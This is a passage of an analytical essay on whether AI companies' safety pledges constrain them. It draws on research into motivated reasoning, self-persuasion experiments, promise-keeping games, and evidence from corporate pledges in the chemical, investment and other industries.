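| Promotion, funding and team choice | People and safety projects that help revenue advance, and employees with different views end up in different teams | Varies by team and rank |

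None of these requires a plot. Kovařík expects most of them to arise from ordinary business practice, because competition favours companies whose habits help their profits. The differences in the last column affect how to interpret the evidence. Private messages at a company that had silenced its dissenters would be full of worry, which would support the show hypothesis. A company that had never hired dissenters might be just as dangerous, even though its private messages would be sincere and cheerful.

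Kovařík offers the list as "an existence proof rather than an accurate picture" of what drives AI companies. Kovařík does not claim to know which mechanisms matter most, and allows that together they could even push companies towards responsible behaviour. An OpenAI employee who replied to the post thought selective hiring was very real and compartmentalisation mostly unimportant. Kovařík also concedes that a company that dismisses a dissenter loses time and usually gets a less skilled replacement, so refusing to comply has some effect.

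Even with these caveats, the character of a company's staff is weak evidence of how the company behaves. A company with an effective rule could also behave better than most of its employees would choose to.

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Another commenter on Kovařík's post thought the list left out something at least as central. Many employees accept that their company is doing something risky but think it right to continue, because if it failed, power would pass to someone less responsible. This is close to the reason Anthropic gave in 2026 for withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally. The argument has four premises:

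1. Someone else will build a comparable system at about the same time, whatever this company does.
2. That developer would take less care.
3. By taking part, this company makes the less careful developer less likely to lead, and the benefit outweighs any harm from speeding up the race.
4. The company will still be more careful once it is in the lead.

If all four premises are true, building the system lowers the total risk, and the argument holds for anyone who judges actions by their results. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part in a reckless project, no matter who else is doing so, can accept all four and still refuse to build it.

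The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer leads and 20% if a careless one does, and that entering the race gives the careful company a 30% chance of leading. Its entry then lowers the risk by 3 percentage points (0.3 × 10). But if the extra competition also shortens everyone's testing and adds 4 points to the risk whoever leads, the company's entry raises the risk by 1 point overall. These figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses. A company considering entry has an interest in guessing that its influence will be large and its effect on the race small, and Kunda's account implies that people who want to enter will find plausible reasons for both guesses.

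Premise 1 can be true for each company without being true for all of them together. Five developers might each be willing to stop if the other four did. Each correctly expects the others to continue, but they continue only because they all expect this of each other. In that case, the argument supports seeking an agreement to stop at least as strongly as it supports racing. If a developer believed the argument, it would put real effort into reaching such an agreement.

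The argument that a company is better than the alternative also sets no minimum standard. The company can weaken its safeguards whenever the alternative gets worse and still call itself the responsible choice.

If five rival companies each claim to be the safest, at least four are mistaken. Four of the five could correctly claim to be safer than the worst competitor, but that claim justifies less, because if a company closed, its customers and engineers might go to the second-safest developer rather than the worst. The commenter found it worrying that people in so many AI companies believe theirs would use power better than whoever would replace it. An employee whose confidence rests on knowing and trusting her colleagues has the same kind of evidence as her counterparts at the other four companies, so until she has better evidence, she should put the chance that her company is the safest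 at about one in five.

Such claims can all be sincere. Kunda describes research on why most people rate themselves above average. When a trait is ambiguous, as sensitivity is, each person can define it by their own strengths. "Safe" is also ambiguous. One developer might define it by research into how models work, another by gradual release to the public, and a third by preventing any single company from gaining too much power. Each would come first by its own definition. People in the research rated themselves less favourably when they had to use a specific definition, which suggests that rivals would disagree less about who is safest if they first agreed on what to measure.

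### Why reasons given afterwards can be useful

Cushman disputes the impression given so far that rationalisation is a defect. He defines it as constructing, after performing an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. People often go on to adopt those beliefs, and he asks why evolution would have produced minds that do this.

Cushman answers that instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do, and that these contain useful information which conscious reasoning lacks. An infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then explains this by a belief that heights are dangerous, the explanation is false, but the belief is true and will be useful later. Cushman therefore calls rationalisation a "useful fiction", though he claims only that it helps on average.

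Similarly, engineers at a company might delay a release because it feels wrong, and only later work out that they had no way to withdraw the model if it misbehaved. They could then write that reason into the safety framework, where it would help people who never had the feeling. A reason is not false just because someone came up with it after the decision, and a company that banned such reasons would lose some of what its staff know.

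Cushman's defence of rationalisation depends on where actions come from. He says rationalisation would be counterproductive if they came only from sound reasoning or from error. In his example, a person wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks to the living room by mistake. If she then decides that she never wanted cookies, her mistake has also made her wrong about what she wants.

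A company's habits come largely from what has helped it survive, such as releasing products before its rivals do. If staff rationalise a hurried release, the lesson they draw may be right about staying in business but wrong about safety. Bénabou similarly suggests that shared optimism helped groups through most of human history because they hunted, fought and farmed in conditions where extra effort was worthwhile even when prospects were poor. The same optimism causes trouble in ventures that can end in disaster. Cushman's argument is therefore weakest for decisions that are new, rare and very harmful to get wrong, which are the ones safety frameworks are supposed to govern.

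### Four tests for telling rationalisation from sound reasoning

An outsider who suspects rationalisation faces what *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes as the observational equivalence problem. People usually want their existing beliefs to be true. If they readily accept welcome evidence, the cause may be that wish, or it may be that the evidence fits what they already had good reason to think. Someone who founded an AI company because she believed that careful developers should lead has both the belief and the wish. Four questions help to distinguish the influence of one from the other, though none can do so fully.

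Dated memos and minutes can sometimes show whether a reason came before a decision, and a reason that first appears in the press release deserves suspicion. But *Antecedent rationalization (2020)*, another reply to Cushman, points out that someone tempted to do something irrational is good at adopting beliefs that would justify it before acting. It is therefore better to ask whether the reason came before the company had an interest in believing it. An argument against pausing is more credible if someone at the company made it before there was a product to sell than if it first appeared a month before a pause would have become expensive. A reason that came later can still be correct, as Cushman's example of the infant shows.

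One test of a company's stated reason is whether the company follows it against its own interests. A developer that says it must build advanced models to study their dangers should be willing to hold off if older models serve the research equally well. One that says someone worse would take its place should be willing to help a rival that has become more careful than itself. Small sacrifices are weak evidence because, as Elster observed of constitutional debates, a shrewd advocate avoids principles that match his interests too neatly. It may also take years for the stated reason and the company's interests to conflict.

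Another check is how a company responds when a rival makes the same claim. If a company justifies building AI by its own carefulness, it should either accept that justification from a competitor or name a difference that outsiders can verify. If it accepts the justification, it has less reason to stay ahead of that competitor, because a careful competitor is not the "someone worse" in the argument. A company can have good grounds for rejecting a rival's claim, such as a record of skipped safety tests. Its own culture and good intentions are not sufficient grounds, because the rival can cite the same.

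The last question is whether anyone named in advance the evidence that would prove the reason wrong. A company that says it cannot slow down because competitors are close behind could state how large a lead would be enough for it to slow down, and how it would measure that lead. It could also have its staff record how far they trust an evaluation before they see the model's score, much as some participants in an experiment described by Hutmacher and colleagues judged a study's methods without knowing what it had found. On Kunda's account, this should help because people who do not yet know which conclusion the evidence supports cannot search their memories for reasons to dismiss it. A company can still defeat the test by naming evidence that is unlikely to appear, so the answer is more informative when a critic has chosen the evidence.

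## Experiments on self-persuasion and promise-keeping

Experimenters can get around the observational equivalence problem by randomly assigning people an interest in one conclusion or another. If they use a coin toss to assign the side each person argues for, and the two sides then form different beliefs about the same facts, taking a side must have caused the difference.

### Taking a side before reading the evidence

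Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) had 94 people bargain in pairs over a lawsuit based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned one person in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other to be the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other had read them too. Before bargaining, each privately wrote down what settlement would be fair and guessed what the judge had awarded, and could earn money for accuracy. The only difference in procedure between pairs was whether they learned their roles before or after reading the testimony.

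*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) compares effect sizes across this literature. By its figures, pairs who knew their sides while reading disagreed by about $26,000 more about the fair settlement, and by about $25,500 more about what the judge would award, than pairs who learned their sides after reading. Each difference is roughly a quarter of the sum in dispute. The pairs who knew their sides while reading also failed to settle more often.

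Both groups wanted to win by the time they wrote down their estimates, so wanting to win cannot explain the difference. The bias must have arisen while they were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute this to selective evaluation of information, which fits Kunda's account of how people search for reasons. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found largely similar results, though the effects were on average about half as large.

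More information can make bias worse. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) simulated a wage dispute in which a strike cost both parties money. Strikes lasted longer when the negotiators' ideas of a fair wage were more biased, and giving the negotiators background information about the dispute increased the bias. With more information, each side has more to select from. Safety evaluations of AI models also produce a lot of information, and an evaluator who learns the launch date before reading the results is in the same position as a negotiator who knew which side she was on before reading about the dispute.

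Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, also studied the effect of order, using a financial incentive. They had 900 online workers advise clients choosing between two investments, with a commission for recommending one of them. Advisers who learned of the commission before reviewing the investments were more likely to believe the client would prefer the commissioned one than those who learned of it afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues report a difference of 34 percentage points.

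Nobody paid these advisers for accurate beliefs, so some may have reported beliefs only to justify their advice to the experimenters. That explanation is less plausible for an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017), in which 99 people gave similar advice and then chose an investment for themselves, with their own earnings at stake. Those who had been offered a commission for recommending one asset were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it.

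### Paying people to be accurate

People who take a partisan position only because their role requires it should tell the truth when they can earn money by doing so in private. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this with 112 people recruited through local newspapers and on two university campuses in Pittsburgh. They worked in groups of four on the sale of a firm, as buyer, seller and an agent for each. The agents first gave their clients advice that both clients could see. They then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would read, and were told to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the firm at $14 million, and an agent whose valuation came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

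The private valuations of the firm remained partisan, averaging $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. The agents knew that their roles had affected them but badly underestimated by how much. Sellers' agents thought their valuations were about $0.9 million too high, and buyers' agents thought theirs were about $0.1 million too low. These estimates account for $1 million of a gap of almost $8 million.

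Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some a share of the client's gains, and some a small fee with the prospect of more work if the client was pleased. The bias did not differ detectably between these groups, and agents on the flat fee were biased even though they gained nothing from it. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI company employees without shares would judge impartially.

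Another experiment, with 112 new people, varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. The gap between the two kinds of agent was $5.2 million, and how well agents knew their clients made no significant difference to it. Agents could also bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure. Although 57% of them took the bet, only 25% of the valuations were within that range.

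An older experiment suggests why money might matter less than expected. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had people tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people who received nothing, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. According to Festinger's theory of dissonance, those paid $20 had less need to adjust their beliefs because the money explained what they had said.

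Roles bias professionals too, though the effect may be smaller. Moore and colleagues gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. Half read that the company in the case had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The cases were hypothetical, and the auditors had reason to guard against bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

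The agents' bias may have come from having one side's arguments fresh in their minds, rather than from wishing for a result, because they had just read their client's figure and written one-sided advice. Moore and colleagues give this explanation some weight, although the effect of the role persisted when they allowed for the client's own valuation. Either way, the agents seem to have believed what they wrote, which weakens the case for heavy penalties. Penalties are much less likely to deter someone who thinks she has corrected for her role, but has misjudged the amount, than someone who knows she is shading a judgment.

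### Arguing a case to others

The agents served a client, but people in an AI company also have to persuade outsiders of their own competence, and von Hippel and Trivers expected self-deception to be most useful for that. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test and told a random half that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The average estimate was 62.0% among those who expected to persuade someone and 57.8% among the others.

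That result lost statistical significance if a single extreme answer was removed. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele ran the experiment again with 400 new people, the gap was larger, at 60.8% against 54.4%. They also tested whether the extra confidence helped the candidates. Before the interviews, each candidate received a hint about their result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so luck made some candidates more confident than others who had done equally well. Each additional percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of the candidate by about a third of a point. Candidates could say only one sentence, stating their chances, but about half of the benefit came through something other than the number they gave.

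Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), whose team included von Hippel, likewise found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could learn how they had done, they looked for information in a way that made good news more likely. The effect on their estimates was small, about two-thirds of a correct answer on a scale from 0 to 31.

Debating competitions are closer to the work of a professional advocate. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, covering 19 motions on subjects such as the regulation of large technology companies. The tournaments randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion and gave the debaters 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, the debaters estimated the probability that various factual statements were true, knowing that accurate answers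 improved their chance of a prize. The statements included some that would have helped each side if true.

Before debaters knew which side they would argue, the two groups held the same beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, each side thought the facts that suited it were more likely to be true, and the two groups' beliefs differed by 7 percentage points. Debaters also became more confident, by about 6 points, that their side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. Their values changed less than their beliefs. When they divided money between a charity connected with the motion and a neutral one, their side had no significant effect on the split before the debate and a small effect afterwards.

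Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably reduce the bias. The gap on facts narrowed to 5 points and the gap in confidence widened to 8, but neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, because they could name more opposing arguments after the debate than before it. At the two online tournaments, most of the gap on facts remained at the end, after debaters had argued other motions. Offering a €50 prize instead of €5 had no clear effect either. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias about facts as the others, but were just as confident in their side.

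The judges at the online tournaments, who were not assigned a side, predicted the bias fairly well, though they overestimated it on factual questions. A community can therefore know about self-persuasion and still be subject to it. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side also scored higher, so a debating society that promoted its best performers would somewhat favor people who believed what they were told to argue.

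The table gives differences in private belief in standard deviations, so that results measured in dollars, percentages and test scores can be compared. The figures for Moore and colleagues are calculated from their published averages.

| Experiment | People | What chance or the experimenter varied | Difference in belief | Repeated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babcock and others (1995) | 94 | Learning one's side before or after reading | 1.09 (fair settlement); 0.93 (judge's award) | Yes, by Hippel and Hoeppner: 0.65 and 0.39 |
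| Moore and colleagues, paid agents | 56 agents | Working for the seller or the buyer | About 1.2 | By the same team: about 1.0 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele | 688 in two experiments | Expecting to persuade an interviewer | 0.31 | The second experiment repeated the first |
| Soldà and colleagues | 600 | Expecting to persuade in writing | 0.11 | No exact repeat known by 2021 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues, debaters | 473 | Arguing for or against a motion | 0.26 (facts); 0.23 (confidence); 0.05 (donations) | Similar on beliefs at offline and online tournaments |

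Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that their average effect was 21% of the average in the laboratory studies they reviewed. That laboratory average includes a figure of 1.52 standard deviations for the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, which looks too high because a 34-point difference in a yes-or-no answer cannot be much more than one standard deviation when the spread is measured across two equal groups. But leaving out both commission experiments raises the ratio only to about 25%. The laboratory figures may also be inflated because journals prefer striking results and experimenters choose topics on which people are easily swayed. For a skilled advocate arguing a real question, about a quarter of a standard deviation is a better estimate of the effect than the laboratory average.

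### Keeping a promise at a cost

In the cost model, a company with nothing to lose by breaking a promise breaks it. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, created almost exactly that situation for individuals. One player decided whether to trust another with a joint project. The other could then cooperate, or keep more money and leave the first with nothing. The players were anonymous and played only once. Cooperation could also fail by chance, so a first player who received nothing could not be sure of having been cheated. In some games, the second player could send a written message beforehand. Many of these messages were promises, though nothing enforced them. When messages were allowed, more first players trusted and more second players cooperated.

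Charness and Dufwenberg explained this by guilt. A promise raises the other person's expectations, and people dislike disappointing expectations they know about. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tried to separate that motive from a dislike of breaking one's word. After players had exchanged messages, he gave some of them a new partner and showed them what that partner's previous partner had promised. The new partners did not know about the switch, so they expected just as much as the old ones. Players were more likely to cooperate if they had made the promise themselves, but not if someone else had made it.

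Expectations still seem to matter when people made the promise themselves. In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied how far recipients could count on a promise being kept. People treated recipients better when the recipients had more reason to rely on them.

Vanberg's result is awkward for companies because the people who must keep a commitment are often not the people who made it. A chief executive who signed a safety policy may feel bound by it even when nobody would notice a breach. Her successor, or a product manager who joined later, is more like the player who inherits a stranger's promise. A company could have each new executive make the commitment personally, although Vanberg did not test that remedy.

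The players in these games also had fewer ways to get out of a promise than a company has. Cooperation had one fixed meaning, and nobody could announce between the message and the decision that circumstances had changed. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about the temptation to break a promise, openly or secretly, but almost none about the temptation to revise or reinterpret one.

### Moral reminders and groups

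A mission statement might work more simply, by reminding people of their values when they are tempted. The best-known evidence for this came from Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*. They asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, and then paid them for solving number puzzles. Among the students who marked their own work, and so could claim more than they had solved, those who had recalled the commandments claimed fewer correct answers.

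Verschuere and colleagues (2018) did not reproduce the effect in a registered replication, in which many laboratories repeated the experiment under a single plan fixed in advance. Students who could cheat claimed about as many correct answers whichever list they had recalled, and the small difference was in the opposite direction from the original. There is therefore little reason to expect much from displaying a company's mission on the office wall. The experiment did not test whether a rule that names a required act would work, because the students recalled general principles and nobody told them how to mark the puzzles.

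Most of these experiments studied people deciding alone, whereas companies make their important decisions in meetings. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (Kocher, Schudy and Spantig, 2018), people could earn more by misreporting a number, first individually and then after talking in a small group. They lied more in the groups. The members exchanged more arguments for lying than for honesty, and talking changed their view of what the others considered acceptable. Lying increased whether or not the members' pay was linked, which suggests that much of the increase came from hearing one another's excuses. Members of a safety review who all have the same interest could likewise talk one another into dishonesty, though a respected dissenter might prevent this.

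### From the laboratory to a company

The debaters' bias would change few decisions by itself. The tournament judges' beliefs fell about midway between those of the two sides, so arguing a case moved a debater about 3.5 points away from neutral. If a company releases a model whenever its staff think it is at least 90% likely to be safe, a 3.5-point shift would change the decision only for models that impartial staff would have put between 86.5% and 90%.

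Such a shift does more harm in a company than its size suggests, because colleagues share it. Combining many employees' views cancels out their independent mistakes, but not a bias that comes from having the same employer.

The effect could grow or shrink over time. The debaters argued each motion for an hour and then moved to another, often taking a side that went against their politics. An employee argues for one company over several years, to recruits, customers and her own family. Nobody has randomly assigned people to do that, so it is unclear whether self-persuasion accumulates or levels off after the first few weeks. Employees also receive news that debaters do not. Seeing a model misbehave in public can correct a belief that an hour of argument could not, provided the failure comes early enough and is not itself catastrophic.

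Self-persuasion may persist even when the risk is a catastrophe rather than a lost €50 prize, because a single employee's estimate rarely decides a release. She loses little personally if she errs toward a comfortable belief, much as the debaters gave up only about €2 in expected winnings on a €50 question, but she can lose her job over an uncomfortable one. A chief executive's beliefs do affect the outcome, and none of these experiments studied anyone with comparable power.

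Random assignment also excludes the effects of hiring and resignation, which may shape a company's beliefs more than persuasion does. The experiments show that a role can create a convenient belief in someone who did not choose the role, but they cannot show how much of the optimism at an AI company arose that way and how much its employees brought with them. Someone who chose a side may shift towards it less than a debater assigned to it at random, because she already leaned that way, and she can leave if she changes her mind.

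The finding that transfers best to AI companies is that order matters. People judged a lawsuit or an investment more evenly when they studied it before learning what they stood to gain. Besides having evaluators commit themselves before they see a score, a company could withhold the release schedule from them, or even the identity of the model they are testing. The auditors' answers suggest that outside reviewers would help less if they still thought of the company as their client.

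## Studies of corporate pledges in other industries

Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to make pledges, so they compare companies that chose to make one with companies that did not, or follow the same companies before and after they made one. Public pledges by chemical manufacturers, large American employers and investment firms each had many signatories, which gives researchers large enough samples for these comparisons. Few of these pledges came with a penalty for breaking them.

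### Responsible Care

Accidents in the 1980s, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal that killed thousands of people, damaged the reputation of the American chemical industry. Over the decade, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its codes listed over 100 management practices, but each firm set its own targets, so a firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Firms assessed their own progress each year, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short by the time King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

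The study used data on the toxic releases that American plants must report by law, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but that method can estimate the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period. They concluded that the programme had not made members improve faster, but were cautious about saying that it had slowed them down.

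Before 1990, future members and other firms had been cutting emissions at similar rates. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, it changed non-members' conduct as well, and comparing members with them understates how useful the programme was.

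The codes also covered more than toxic releases. Members may have prepared better for emergencies or handled their suppliers more carefully, and the study would not have detected these improvements.

### Who chooses to pledge

The chemical firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more than other firms of their size and sector. A firm with a bad record has more to gain from membership, since after an accident it can say that it followed the industry's standard.

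Suppose a firm that emits 150 tonnes joins the programme and a similar firm that emits 100 tonnes does not. Both then cut their emissions by 10% for unrelated reasons, to 135 and 90 tonnes. The programme had no effect, but comparing only these totals would suggest that it encourages pollution.

Comparing changes instead of totals solves the problem in this example, but it can create the opposite error. The dirtier firm probably has more cheap improvements left to make. If it would have cut its emissions by 20% anyway, the programme would get credit for the extra 10%. King and Lenox took each firm's starting level into account and still found that members improved more slowly than expected.

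### The Business Roundtable statement

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, held from 1997 that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a new statement that committed them to deliver value to all stakeholders, including employees, customers, suppliers and communities. The statement required no specific action, so it resembles an AI company's mission statement more than a safety framework.

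Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 listed signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, weighted to match the signatories in size, profitability, growth and several other respects. In the years just before and after signing, signatories were 21 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have broken a federal law. The gap was 14 points for labour laws and 11 for environmental laws. Per dollar of revenue, signatories also emitted more carbon from their own operations and the energy they bought. None of these gaps narrowed after they signed.

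Agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters nevertheless scored the signatories higher than their peers. In earlier work, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that ESG ratings correlate with how much a company discloses, but not with its emissions or its record of obeying the law.

The violations were mostly small. The median fine for a workplace safety offence was under $10,000, and signatories did no worse than their peers on major labour settlements or securities cases. The main comparison is of 2018 with 2020, when the pandemic disrupted everyone's operations, though averaging two years on each side gave similar results. Even a company that meant to change might need more than two years to do it.

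Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for signs of the commitment to stakeholders in the official documents of 128 companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. Within two years, 105 of them had updated their corporate governance guidelines. Nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Shareholders of 26 signatories filed proposals about how to carry out the statement. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said that signing had not required them to change anything.

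These findings concern documents, which lawyers draft partly to limit what others can demand. A company could have treated its workers better without telling its shareholders that it was obliged to, although there is little sign of that in the violation records. The companies' answer that nothing needed to change is also ambiguous, because it would come both from a chief executive who had signed for publicity and from one who sincerely thought the company already served everyone well. The sincere executive fits the belief hypothesis, but on average would have been wrong to think the company behaved better than its peers.

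Dammann and Lawrence (2024), by contrast, found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Leaving a market usually costs money, so this is better evidence than a press release. But it doesn't show that signing caused the decision, since the companies that signed may simply have been those most sensitive to public criticism. Dammann and Lawrence also report that signatories had better ESG ratings, but those ratings came from Refinitiv, one of the two agencies whose scores Raghunandan and Rajgopal had found to favour signatories despite their violations.

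### Investors who promised to invest responsibly

Pension funds, asset managers and other institutions can sign the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment. By the end of 2021, signatories managed more than $120 trillion. In *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022) examined whether signatories invested in companies with better ESG ratings than other institutions did.

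"Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?" (2022) tested whether institutions that signed the Principles for Responsible Investment held companies with better environmental, social and governance ratings than institutions that had not signed. Signatories outside the United States did. American signatories held companies with ratings no better than those held by American non-signatories, and the ratings were worse if the signatories had recently earned poor returns, sold to the general public or joined late. Funds with poor returns and retail customers have a clear incentive to sign, since a responsible label can help them attract clients. American signatories also did not improve companies' ratings after investing in them.

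The University of Geneva paper *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* summarises explanations for why investors sign responsible investment principles without following them, including commercial motives and uncertainty about fiduciary duties, which fund managers legally owe to their clients. A manager who fears a lawsuit for putting anything above returns may sign the principles and then invest as before. The public benefit corporation form is meant to remove that kind of doubt for directors, so an AI company that has adopted it has less excuse for not following its stated mission.

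This study also uses an ESG rating as its outcome. If ratings mainly reward disclosure, signatories outside the United States might have a better record only because they bought shares in companies that publish longer reports.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

A target with a number and a date should be harder to evade than a statement of values, because anyone can check whether the company met it. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms that had registered a 2020 target for reducing their greenhouse gas emissions with CDP, the largest collection of companies' climate disclosures. Of these, 633 (61%) reported success, 88 (8.5%) reported failure, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target before the outcome was due.

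Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that in 2020 Finnair's financial statements did not mention the airline's target for that year. They listed two new targets, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Not every target that disappeared had been missed. Some firms replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, and as a group these firms reduced emissions about as much as those that reported success. But Jiang and colleagues could use firms' own figures to work out the results for the disappeared targets that set an absolute level of emissions, and 63% of those would have failed. If the same share held for all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 firms missed their targets, or 28% instead of 8.5%. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of them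 happened in 2020.

The media covered three of the 88 admitted failures and none of the disappearances. Firms that failed suffered no significant fall in share price, environmental ratings or media sentiment compared with those that succeeded. Yet firms' ratings and media coverage had improved when they first announced their targets. In terms of the cost model, L was close to zero for most firms, and so was R, the cost of dropping the promise.

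All three firms that the media covered had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by about 6% and 4% relative to what the market would predict in the days around the coverage, and both firms faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are weak evidence, and other news may have moved the shares. Still, a manager who looked at them would conclude that admitting a failure is riskier than not mentioning it.

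Jiang and colleagues also found that fewer firms met their targets in countries that required environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon, because more of the targets there disappeared. They suggest that these firms were under more pressure to succeed, which made dropping a target less damaging than missing it. The cost model predicts this when the penalty for breaking a commitment rises but the penalty for revising it stays low. Their other explanation is that firms in other countries may report success less reliably.

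The 61% of firms that succeeded are not evidence that targets constrain companies, because firms chose their own targets, reported their own results and already had better environmental records than other firms in the database. Many may have promised reductions they already expected to make. The study probably also undercounts disappearances, because Jiang and colleagues classed a firm as successful if it met one target and quietly dropped another.

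| Study | Sample | Compared with | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| King and Lenox | About 1,500 chemical firms, 130 to 160 of them members | Non-members | Members improved no faster | Measures toxic releases only; the programme may have affected non-members too |
| Raghunandan and Rajgopal | 141 Roundtable signatories | 3,961 weighted peers | More violations, and no improvement after signing | Mostly minor offences; short follow-up |
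| Bebchuk and Tallarita | 128 Roundtable signatories | Their own earlier documents | 9 of 105 updated guidelines changed the wording on purpose | Examines documents, not conduct |
| Gibson Brandon and colleagues | Institutional investors who signed the UN-backed principles | Investors who did not sign | Better ratings outside the US; no better within it | Relies on ESG ratings |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,041 firms with 2020 emissions targets | Each other, by outcome | 31% of firms stopped reporting on their targets | Firms report their own results; cannot show what they would have done without a target |

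### Stated values and employees' sense of purpose

Pledges might matter less than whether the people in a company share its values. Raghunandan and Rajgopal describe several studies of this. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) found no association between the values companies advertise on their websites and what the companies are worth. Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019) used surveys that asked employees, for example, whether their work had special meaning and whether they were proud to say where they worked. Companies whose employees answered more positively later had better profits and share returns. In a follow-up, Gartenberg and Serafeim found that this sense of purpose was weaker in publicly listed companies.

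These studies measure success in money, so they do not show whether a purpose ever made a company give anything up. Raghunandan and Rajgopal object that such research counts a company as fulfilling its purpose if its employees feel good about working there. Engineers who believe in an AI company's mission might work harder and increase its earnings without the mission changing any of its decisions. The link with profit also gives investors a reason to encourage that belief. The lower scores at listed companies are interesting given Anthropic's prospectus, but they could be lower because listed companies are older and larger, or because companies with a strong sense of purpose avoid the stock market.

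### Conditions under which pledges work

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear power industry also set up its own body to police safety, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees, who wrote its history, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who draw on his account, note three differences from Responsible Care: fewer companies took part, regulation limited the competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish an operator that ignored its peers. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission inspected and ordered a shutdown.

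King later generalised from cases like these in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial checks of compliance, often by third parties. King and Lenox thought that an outsider should impose sanctions, so that members cannot use them against rivals, and that this outsider should be well informed enough to investigate individual firms. A trade association is poorly placed to impose sanctions itself, partly because competition law often restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another.

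By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox's data stop in 1996, so their result applies to the programme before these changes and does not show whether outside verification helped.

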